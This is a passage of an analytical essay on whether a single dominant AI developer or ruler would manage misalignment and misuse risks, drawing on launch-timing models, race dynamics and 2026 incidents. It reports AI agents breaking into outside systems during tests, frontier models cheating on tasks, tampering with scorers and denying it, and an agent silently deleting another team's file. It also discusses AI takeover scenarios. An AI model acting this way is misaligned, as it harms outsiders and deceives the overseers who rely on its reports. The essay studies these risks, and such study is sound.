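Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) studies the same choice for everyone alive today. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without it. In his basic model, people have 40 years left on average, and a successful launch raises that to 1,400 years by giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy at any risk below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

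When waiting makes the launch safer, the best time to launch is when the safety gained from a little more delay no longer outweighs the chance of dying in the meantime. In Bostrom's formula, this happens when the launch risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ is the rate afterwards, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. The table applies the formula to a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a quarter each year, as in the example above.

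| Who decides | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with 10 years left to live | Now | 20% |
| Someone with 20 years left | After 1.1 years | 15% |
| Someone with 40 years left | After 3.3 years | 8% |
| Someone concerned only with humanity's survival | After 14 years | 0.35% |

The last row assumes a 0.1% chance each year that something other than AI destroys humanity. Humanity can wait much longer than any one person can, because it is much less likely to die in a given year. This helps explain why *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity. A leader who very much wants to avoid a catastrophe may therefore still launch AI years earlier than would be best for everyone else.

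Bostrom describes a conflict between groups of people. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose by launching early, while comfortable people with many years ahead of them have more reason to wait. He sets aside the interests of future generations and says that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favoring rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. But even someone who rejects Bostrom's way of valuing lives can use it to predict what a selfish leader would do. An aging ruler who hopes that AI will cure him might reason this way.

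### Insecurity and impatience

The threat of losing power shortens a ruler's time horizon, much as a serious illness does. Olson describes an autocrat who cares only about getting through the next year. This ruler gains by seizing any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield in that year, and so behaves like a roving bandit. Safety research takes resources now and brings its benefits later, so such a ruler has little reason to fund it.

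The effect of insecurity depends on what happens to leaders who lose office. A deposed dictator may end up in prison or dead, while a prime minister who loses an election can retire and still enjoy the benefits of a well-run launch. Suppose the 8% in the example is entirely the chance of losing an election, and that a successful launch would be worth half as much to the leader out of office. If the successor also launches with a 15% risk, waiting is worth 0.92 × 0.85 + 0.08 × 0.85 × 0.5, or 81.6%, which is enough to make the leader wait.

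Olson also argues that subjects who say "long live the king" have good reason to mean it, because a ruler who expects to stay in power has more reason to look after the country. A king who wants his daughter to succeed him has reason to think even further ahead. But an absolute ruler can't guarantee an orderly succession, because anyone with the independent power to install the next ruler could also remove the present one.

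An impatient leader may launch now or wait, depending on how much they value another year of ordinary rule. If the leader with a 4% chance of losing power values a success next year 3% less than a success today, the value of waiting falls from 81.6% to 79.2% of a certain success now, and the leader launches. If the leader also values the year of ordinary rule at 2% of a certain success now, waiting is worth 81.2%, and the leader waits.

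Bostrom finds that impatience can make people want to launch AI later or sooner. If a successful launch would mainly add years in the distant future, impatient people prefer to wait, because they give those years little weight and an early launch puts the near ones at risk. If it would make life much better at once, they want it sooner. So a king who enjoys his present life may delay, while an equally impatient ruler who is losing a war may not.

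### How much the research helps

The choice also depends on how fast research lowers the risk. If a year of research cut the risk from 20% to 19%, even a leader with a 2% chance of losing power during that year would launch now. Waiting would give the leader a 79.4% chance (0.98 × 0.81) of keeping power and avoiding misaligned AI, compared with 80% for launching now.

Faster safety progress makes caution attractive to many more leaders. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can test the actual system and use it in their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. If the drop in risk from 20% to 15% took only three months, a leader with an 8% yearly chance of losing power would have about a 2% chance of losing it in that time. The chance of success would then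 be 0.98 × 0.85, or about 83%, if the leader waited, compared with 80% for launching at once. Only a leader whose yearly chance of losing power was above about 22% would launch at once.

Even quite insecure leaders may pause briefly out of self-interest when a pause is most useful. Bostrom favors moving quickly toward AGI and being ready to slow down before full deployment, and many of his scenarios call for a pause of months or a few years. But a self-interested leader will end the pause once it stops being worthwhile to them, which may be long before others would accept the remaining risk.

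A pause also has dangers. Gan's race model separates the danger of training a stronger system from the danger of running the existing one. A pause removes only the danger of training, although safety research continues to lower the danger of running the system. In the main scenario, a year of safety research at the usual level of effort cuts both dangers by about 64% at every later level of capability.

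Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, looks at a single lab that doesn't know how productive its safety research will be. The lab wants to promise both a cap on its monthly risk and a limit on how long it will delay, but it can guarantee both only if the research is productive enough. A selfish leader faces a similar problem, since a risk that falls slowly may still be too high when the leader is no longer willing to wait.

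A single leader could also wait too long. Bostrom warns that if the people in control are always healthy and secure enough to prefer a delay, each new group may postpone the launch again. Competition would probably end such a delay, but a single dominant actor has no competitors. People who could have benefited from a reasonably safe launch would die in the meantime.

### What the leader hopes to gain

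Whether caution is worthwhile also depends on what the leader wants from AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates how large a one-time risk of human extinction a society should accept for faster economic growth. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

In one version, AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. If doubling someone's consumption always adds about the same amount of well-being, society should accept a risk of up to 35%. If there is instead a ceiling on how much well-being consumption can provide, as in the standard economic model with a risk aversion of 2, the limit falls to 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7.1%.

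As Jones points out, rich people should be much less willing to gamble their lives on higher living standards. With a risk aversion of 2, an average American values a year of life at six years of their own consumption, while someone ten times as rich values it at 69 years of their own much higher consumption. A tyrant who is already rich should therefore want very good odds before risking what they have for more wealth.

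Wealth doesn't protect a ruler from old age, so he could still gain from AI that extends life. If AI would also halve the death rate, the acceptable risk in Jones's model rises from 4.9% to 29%. Jones calculates what is best for society, but an individual faces the same trade-off, so a tyrant who would never risk his life for money might risk it to live another hundred years.

Power could also tempt a self-interested leader. Olson observes that autocrats' appetites for military power, prestige and larger domains cost their societies more than their personal luxuries do. Jones's model does not include the desire for power, which may not level off as the desire for consumption does. A ruler who wants to run the world, and sees running one country as failure, would accept risks that a ruler content with one country would not.

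### Failures that harm only outsiders

So far, we have used "catastrophe" to mean an outcome that ruins the leader. But misalignment can also do damage that falls almost entirely on other people, as several AI incidents did in 2026.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. According to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

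Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) describe similar intrusions by other developers' models.

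These agents intruded on outsiders and left their developers in charge. The developers had reasons to respond, including bad publicity and the threat of new regulation, but a developer faces such consequences only if other people discover the harm and can do something about it. In the Medicare case, the Australian government could not respond for months because it did not know about the harm.

Legal liability can lead a developer to take some of the precautions that a developer with more concern for others would take anyway. Suppose, as before, that preventing intrusions would cost a developer 20 and save outsiders 100. If the developer expects to bear 10% of the damage through fines and lost customers, it will not pay for prevention, but it will if courts raise its share to 30%.

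A single leader may be harder to hold accountable in this way. Customers who need the most capable AI cannot switch to an equal competitor, and a government running its own project may ignore foreign courts. Borders also limit an encompassing interest, since a ruler who collects a third of his own country's income may lose nothing when his AI damages a hospital system on another continent.

Some safety work protects everyone regardless of the leader's motives. If researchers find a way to make AI agents reliably stay within their instructions, that should prevent both a coup against the leader and an accidental attack on a stranger's database. Other precautions, such as guarding the leader's servers or training a system never to resist its owner, protect the leader but do little for people whose computers the system might enter by mistake.

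### Which leaders have enough reason to be careful

The self-interest argument works best for a leader who is healthy, secure in office and reasonably patient, and who already has a great deal to lose. If research can quickly reduce the risk of AI takeover, such a leader has good reason to wait, even if that leader is a tyrant. The argument may not apply to a decent leader who is seriously ill and hopes that AI will provide a cure.

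A leader does not have to be trustworthy to avoid misalignment that would ruin it. The traits it needs are modest, but not every leader will avoid such misalignment, because a good deal of bad luck or ambition can get in the way. When the harm falls on outsiders, those traits are not enough, and the leader must either care about the people affected or answer to someone who can penalize it.

Even a leader with every reason to be careful is trying to build an AI that is safe for that leader. A tyrant might spend years making sure that his system never disobeys him, and then order it to identify and arrest his critics. His caution would have removed the danger of an AI takeover, but it would also have given him a more reliable system to use against his critics.

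## Whether the leader would know the risk and judge it well

So far, the leaders in these examples have known the risk exactly, but real leaders act on what they believe it to be. In one example, a leader with a 4% yearly chance of losing power waited because a year of research would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%. Suppose the same leader believes that today's risk is only 10%, and that a year of research would remove a quarter of it. Launching now seems to offer a 90% chance of success, and waiting only 0.96 × 0.925, or 88.8%. The leader therefore launches, even though the real risk is still 20%. This leader waits only if the perceived risk is above about 14%, so self-interest no longer makes the leader wait if they underestimate the risk by six percentage points.

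Self-interest protects only a leader who has accurate beliefs about misalignment, advisers who report bad news, the technical skill to act on that news, and subordinates who carry out cautious orders. A leader with an independent 90% chance of meeting each condition has only a 66% chance of meeting all four.

### Accurate beliefs

Experts disagree widely about misalignment. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more. They also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. So a leader who wants to hurry can easily find a qualified expert who is not worried.

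A good record can also mislead. Rendall and colleagues fear that apparent success in aligning AGI would make governments and companies complacent, just as decades without nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence will always work. A system with a 1% chance of causing a disaster each month has a 79% chance of causing none in two years, so two years without a disaster are only weak evidence that the system is safe.

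Developers can find it hard even to judge how fast they are moving. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, also read a private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still found a figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Brinsa adds that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative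 than "less than two".

Anthropic's safety policy uses the factor of two to define dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that the company had already reached it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The data could support either reading. According to Brinsa, METR's main analysis of benchmark scores showed progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

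Anthropic's private estimate was closer to METR's than its public wording suggested, so the case is better evidence of a gap between what a developer knows and what it publishes than of ignorance. Self-interest gives a leader a reason to learn the truth, but not necessarily to publish it.

Some of the outsiders were further off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Staff impressions would not have settled the matter either. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, although the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. An employee may set up experiments much faster but still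 have to wait for training runs, or find that the experiments lead nowhere.

### Advisers who report bad news

A leader of a large project learns most things from other people, so a lack of warnings is reassuring only if those people would pass warnings on. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system is dangerous, and that tests detect the danger 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If advisers report every warning and the leader hears none, the chance that the system is dangerous falls to 2.4%. If they pass on only a third of the warnings and the leader hears none, the chance is still about 15%, but a leader who wrongly believes they report every warning will think it is 2.4%.

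Advisers may keep quiet because a ruler punishes people who bring bad news, or because their bonuses depend on a launch date. A self-interested leader has good reason to protect and reward those who speak up. Doing so is harder for a tyrant, because officials who feel safe telling him that his AI project is failing may also feel safe criticizing his government.

The leader could ask AI systems instead, since they have no careers to protect, but an obedient AI may flatter him, and current systems do not reliably report their own misconduct. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited.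 It had not specifically prompted any model to cheat. Its automated monitor may have missed some cases, so it treats its figures as lower bounds.

### The skill to act

A leader who sees the danger must also be able to reduce it. All the leading developers have reasons to stop their agents from cheating, since customers do not want software that only pretends to do its job, but their results differ widely. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Across 20 models, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

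*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) tests each model on 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

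Scores varied widely among models from the same developer, so they don't simply rank developers by skill. Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs while Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences mean little. Google's newest models also did well on a different test of whether hidden instructions in a document or web page can hijack an agent. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to developers.

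Both the tracker and METR's review concern competing firms, so they are only indirect evidence about a single leader. A firm without close rivals might have more time to fix cheating, or less reason to do so. But the results show that firms with similar incentives can still differ in the systems they build and in how good their judgment is. With several developers, customers can avoid the models that cheat most, whereas a single leader's weaknesses would affect everyone who relied on the most capable AI.

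### Subordinates who carry out cautious orders

A decision to be careful has no effect if nobody carries it out. *Against racing to AGI* mentions press reports that OpenAI did not keep a promise to give 20% of the computing power it had secured to its "superalignment" team, which worked on aligning AI more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. If those reports are right, outsiders could learn little from the promise about how much safety research the company was doing, regardless of whether senior leaders had changed their minds or other projects had taken the computing power.

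Precautions can also fail without anyone disobeying. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, so during those months its executives could have believed that a safeguard was in place when it was not.

As AI systems take over more of a developer's work, they will carry out more of its safety measures too. An agent that cheats on ordinary tasks might also record a safety test as complete without running it. The leader would then need to check the work without relying on the same system, or on another one likely to make the same mistake.

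### Who wins a race

If skipping safety helps a developer take the lead, the leader is likely to be less cautious than the average competitor. Rendall and colleagues warn that those prepared to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins, so a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.4 loses to one with capability 0.5 and safety 0.1.

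The winner may also be unusually optimistic. Suppose five developers are each working toward a system that is too dangerous to launch. Four of them have a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and the fifth, an optimist, has a 30% chance. The average is 10%. But the optimist spends less time on precautions, and so is three times as likely to win as each of the others. The chance that the winner makes the mistake is then (3 × 30% + 4 × 5%)/7, or about 16%.

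Some of this selection happens before the race begins, because people who expect very powerful AI to end in disaster are less likely to start building it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, including several programs run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

How strongly a race favors careless developers depends on what it takes to win. A developer may get ahead because it has more chips or better researchers, and a government might choose a leader partly for its safety record. In Gray Swan's test, the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading companies. Preventing cheating makes an agent more useful, so it may help a developer win. Developers face more pressure to skip precautions that take time without improving the product, such as testing for rare disasters or delaying a launch.

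### When any developer can decide for everyone

Selection affects which developer becomes the leader. A different problem, the unilateralist's curse, arises while several developers can still act on their own. If each can launch a system that would endanger everyone, the most optimistic developer decides whether everyone faces that danger.

A developer may launch an AI that is too risky even if every developer is equally unwilling to take risks. Suppose the true risk of catastrophe is 20%, and five developers agree that nobody should launch if the risk is above 10%. They estimate the risk at 8%, 14%, 20%, 26% and 32%. Their average estimate is right and four of the five would wait, but the developer with the lowest estimate launches. Rendall and colleagues make the same point about AI development, where even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

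The five developers from the race example show how the two problems combine. If any of them can launch, and they make mistakes independently, the chance that at least one wrongly launches is 1 − 0.7 × 0.95⁴, or about 43%.

| Who can launch | Chance of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|
| Any of the five developers | 43% |
| Only the optimist | 30% |
| Only the winner of a race that favors the optimist | 16% |
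| Only one developer, picked at random | 10% |

A secure single leader removes the unilateralist's curse, because nobody else can launch. But the race that produced the leader may have favored the optimist. Even the optimist alone is safer here than all five developers acting freely, since the five include the optimist, but the improvement is smaller than you would expect from the average developer's record. It also lasts only as long as the lead does, because a rival that catches up can decide for itself to launch.

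A single leader could bring back something like the curse within its own project. If several executives can each authorize a launch, the most optimistic of them decides. Repeated assessments can have the same effect. Suppose a leader orders a new assessment every three months and launches after the first favorable one. If each assessment has an independent 10% chance of wrongly finding the system safe, the chance of a mistaken launch within a year is about 34%.

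### Outside scrutiny and time to learn

Competition also helps produce people who can find faults in a developer's work. Engineers at rival companies build similar systems, and some go on to work for outside evaluators. If one developer is years ahead of everyone else, its own staff may be the only people who understand its systems well enough to notice that a safety argument is wrong.

But rivalry also limits scrutiny. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators internal data and let them interview staff. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers, so readers had to rely heavily on METR's judgment. A single leader with a secure lead would have less to fear from publishing such details, although it might still want to keep them from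 thieves.

A single leader might also have less reason to invite evaluators. A company with competitors may invite them to reassure customers who could go elsewhere, but a single leader's customers would have fewer alternatives. Much of this scrutiny already depends on the developer's consent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of the risk report, but Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so.

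A long lead gives the leader more time to find its own mistakes. Rendall and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that the United States should stay ahead partly so that it could "cash in" some of its lead to get safety right. They object that he assumed the leader would treat safety as an important goal.

A single leader can also spend that time studying the most advanced system in existence, though it cannot be sure the lessons will apply to the next one.

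Whether extra time can make up for a lack of outside review depends on why the leader missed a fault. Suppose its own reviewers miss 30 of every 100 serious faults, and outside experts would find 15 of those. If the leader works alone and finds a quarter of the remaining faults every six months, it needs a little over 14 months to find 15. But if 20 of the 30 faults come from an assumption that everyone in the project shares, the leader may never find those 20.

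Time is therefore a good substitute for scrutiny when the leader's methods are sound but slow, but a poor one when they are wrong. A single leader could have both time and scrutiny by giving independent experts lasting access to its systems. Even a selfish leader would benefit from what they found. But a tyrant might keep them out, because anyone who knows how his AI could fail might also know how to turn it against him.

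## When a single leader would protect others from misuse

A leader that has made its AI reliable still has to prevent misuse by deciding who may use it and for what. Any single leader could deny attackers access, but whether it would do so depends on whom the attack would hurt and who would benefit.

### What a leader can do about misuse

A developer can keep dangerous AI from attackers in four main ways. It can secure the model's weights, since a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards. It can screen users, for example by checking that someone who asks about viruses works at a real laboratory. It can withhold a dangerous ability from most or all users. Finally, it can stop others from building equivalent systems.

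Screening and withholding often go together. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. The company planned to release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

With several developers, an attacker needs only one of them to make a mistake. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of approving a disguised request. An attacker who tries all five has a 41% chance of getting help, compared with 10% with only one developer. A single leader also sees every request, so it can notice someone who keeps rephrasing the same question, while five companies might each see one harmless-looking attempt. As with fatal mistakes, though, this advantage disappears if the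 single leader is much more careless than several developers would be.

A leader will find it much harder to stop others from building equivalent AI once its lead starts to run out. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers how the people who control the first AGI might stop others. Unless AI improves very suddenly, Herd expects them to rely on fairly conventional methods, such as hacking rival projects to sabotage them and then monitoring the world for new ones. The attempt could fail or escalate into a nuclear war.

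A decent leader might reasonably refuse to take that risk. Herd worries that dangerous systems would then spread until their least scrupulous owner attacked first. One reader objected that if striking first wins, stopping the rivals cannot be so difficult. Herd replied that even a successful attempt could be bloody enough for people to put it off. A ruthless leader may therefore be more willing than a kind one to keep dangerous AI from spreading. That might protect people from other attackers, but it would leave them with a leader willing to risk a war. Herd hopes instead that the first groups with AGI will declare a worldwide moratorium and share the benefits widely to give other governments a reason to accept the moratorium.

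Any leader with enough skill can use the other three methods. A tyrant can hire security engineers and train a model to refuse requests just as a democratic government can. Leaders differ more in which attacks they consider worth preventing.

### Guarding the weights

Almost every leader, whether well-meaning or tyrannical, wants to guard its weights with secure servers and background checks, because a thief who copied them could wipe out a two-year lead in a day. Protection from theft therefore depends less on the leader's character than on its competence and on how hard others try to break in.

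A single leader leaves fewer systems to guard but attracts stronger attackers, and which effect is larger depends on who is trying to steal the model. Suppose a criminal gang has an independent 10% chance each year of breaking into each of five companies. Its chance of stealing at least one model that year is then 41%. With a single, better-defended project, the gang's chance might fall to 2%, because a more valuable target does not make the gang more skilled.

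A foreign intelligence service, by contrast, can assign more people to a more important target. Suppose it has a 20% chance of succeeding against each of the five companies, or a 67% chance against at least one. If concentrating on a single project would raise its chance of success there to 70%, merging the companies would slightly increase the risk.

Forethought finds the overall effect on theft unclear, for much the same reasons. It thinks centralizing western development is more likely to keep weights from bad actors in general than from China, which is one of the most capable attackers and would have an even stronger motive to steal them. It also doubts a merger is necessary, since the US government could provide strong security to several companies or require them to have it.

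### Four kinds of misuse

A leader that prevents theft of its AI still chooses who can use it. Suppose someone wants to use the AI for an attack that would do 100 units of harm to others. A purely selfish leader prevents the attack only if it would lose more from the attack than from preventing it. The figures below are illustrative.

| Attack | Leader's loss if the attack happens | What the leader gives up to prevent it | What a selfish leader does |
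|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release a pathogen that could reach the leader | 50 | 5 | Prevents it |
| Criminals shut down hospitals in a distant country | 3 | 5 | Allows it |
| An allied government pays for help in hacking exiled journalists | 10 | 25 | Allows it |
| The leader plunders a weaker country's banks | 10 | 40 | Carries it out |

In the first three rows, screening costs the leader 5. Refusing the ally also means losing a payment of 20. In the last row, the leader would have to give up the 40 it hopes to steal.

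A self-interested leader has reason to prevent attacks that threaten it, provided that it recognizes the danger. Even a tyrant would have reason to stop a pathogen released abroad, because it might reach his capital, and stopping it would protect everyone else too. This protection weakens if the leader can shield itself. A ruler with a secret vaccine for his own people might ignore the same pathogen.

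The hospital attack does the leader little harm, because its encompassing interest may end at its own border. Distant strangers still get some protection, because malicious software written for one country's hospitals can spread to the leader's own, and the victims' government may retaliate. Many precautions also work against several kinds of attack. If the leader already checks cybersecurity requests for its own sake, it might give up only 1 instead of 5 by refusing this one, and then even a selfish leader would refuse. It would have much less reason to refuse a foreign militia's request for help in tracking down a local minority, because that harm cannot spread.

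Refusing the allied government would also mean losing a payment. A selfish leader will refuse only if it expects a scandal that would cost it more than the payment is worth, or fears that the ally will later turn the same tools against it. A developer with competitors may lose the sale without helping the journalists, because the ally can buy from someone else. A single leader's refusal would stop the attack, so a leader with some concern for the victims has a stronger reason to refuse. But a single leader can also charge more, which makes the offer more tempting to one that cares only about money.

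When the leader is the attacker, no change to the figures would make its self-interest protect the victims. If the leader would lose more than it gained, it would not want to attack, and there would be nothing to prevent. Fear of retaliation may make some attacks unprofitable, but it protects only people strong enough to retaliate, and a long lead leaves fewer of them.

Gatekeeping does not prevent misuse by the leader itself either, because the leader decides on its own requests. It can make things worse, since a leader that withholds its best AI from everyone else also withholds it from the people it harms. The leader could even use its AI to seize power. Only a trustworthy leader offers protection from this kind of misuse.

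### Weaknesses in encryption

Some recent discoveries show what a developer can do with dangerous knowledge that few others have. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Claude helped find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish the findings without putting anyone's data at risk.

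The company handled a later discovery very differently. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They did not name the algorithms, publish their methods or give exact dates for the discoveries. They also began adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

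*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and newer "post-quantum" standards do not have them.

If a single leader had made these discoveries alone, it could have kept them from criminals, whatever its character, by publishing nothing and making its models refuse related requests. A tyrant would have had an especially strong reason for secrecy, because he could use the weakness only until his targets switched to better encryption. But secrecy alone does not make anyone's data safer. Other people can protect themselves only if the discoverer warns them, and a leader that wants to read their messages will not warn them.

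A dishonest leader that discovered a weakness would stay silent for as long as the weakness was useful. An honest one might also stay silent for months while engineers prepare a repair, so outsiders may be unable to tell the two apart for some time.

Rivals give even a selfish developer some reason to disclose a weakness it discovers. If others have a 10% chance each month of finding the same weakness, the secret has only a 28% chance of lasting a year. The discoverer may then prefer to warn others, take credit for the warning, and repair its own systems before someone else attacks them. Anthropic and OpenAI each made their discoveries while the other was doing similar work. A developer three years ahead of everyone else could expect to exploit such a secret for much longer.

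The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and helps protect American systems, has many times had to choose between reporting a software flaw and exploiting it. The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017) describes EternalBlue, a hacking tool that used a flaw in Microsoft's Windows. The NSA considered telling Microsoft about the flaw but used the tool for more than five years, and warned the company only after the tool was stolen. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but by May the WannaCry ransomware was using EternalBlue to break into Windows computers.

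In 2020, by contrast, the NSA told Microsoft about another severe Windows flaw instead of exploiting it, according to OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process*. Schneier's *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities* cites a claim by Michael Rogers, then the agency's director, that it disclosed 91% of the flaws it discovered. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2022) estimates that the government probably keeps fewer than ten previously unknown flaws each year. These figures are somewhat reassuring, but every flaw counts equally in them, and a single one like EternalBlue can do more harm than many minor ones.

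The same history shows that self-interest favors disclosure when a flaw also exposes one's own side. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union used its own communications equipment, so the NSA could break it without leaving American companies exposed. With the internet, nearly everyone came to use similar systems, so a flaw left open in an enemy's computers is now usually open at home too. A single leader could remove this incentive to disclose by quietly moving its own systems to safer encryption while everyone else stayed exposed. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, but they have publicly urged everyone else to switch as well.

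### The request to pause

The NSA also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop looking for such weaknesses and leave any further research to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, according to a New York Times story summarized in Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request, although VandeHei was unsure whether every company had done so.

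The agency is also considering rules that would give it a first look at significant findings and require security clearances for sensitive work. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' research and use it to break encryption, according to VandeHei. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

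If the NSA got a first look, it would be in the same position as a sole discoverer, at least for a while. It could use that time to warn the owners of vulnerable systems, or to read their messages. Many cryptographers would not trust it to choose well. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that much of the field regards the agency as a malicious actor, even though the agency had published the most useful technical information about the December findings. His understanding is that the outside experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy, so the public cannot easily check what the agency does with those details.

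Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, also expects the restrictions to fail. He told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing down the research itself, since adversaries may make the same discoveries anyway. Goldwasser, a critic of the agency on this point, won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

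These objections are strongest when rivals are close. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. By those figures, the company had used up almost two thirds of the lead. A developer three years ahead could pause for two months with much less risk that someone else would find the same weakness first, but its researchers would still lose two months they could have spent finding flaws for others to repair.

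### Whether anyone needs to be the gatekeeper

A single leader's power to refuse dangerous requests is valuable only if wide access to AI would help attackers more than defenders. People disagree about whether it would, and the answer may differ from one weapon to another.

Herd thinks self-improving AGI would favor whoever attacks first. An attacker could hide the system in a remote place, let it build its own factories, and wait until it had invented a weapon that would work. Defenders would have to prepare for every possible kind of weapon, because the attacker would need only one they had overlooked. Herd thinks the world might survive, though not indefinitely, if a few governments controlled a handful of such systems. If many people had them, preventing an attack might require surveillance of everyone.

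Barak, in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, is more hopeful about cybersecurity. Programmers now leave many flaws unrepaired because new features bring in money and repairs mostly do not. If AI makes programming very cheap, they can do both. Small organizations such as local hospitals could also have AI systems install updates and watch their networks all day, which few of them can afford to pay people to do. Attackers may adopt AI sooner, so Barak expects some new kinds of attack in the short run but more benefit to defenders in the longer run.

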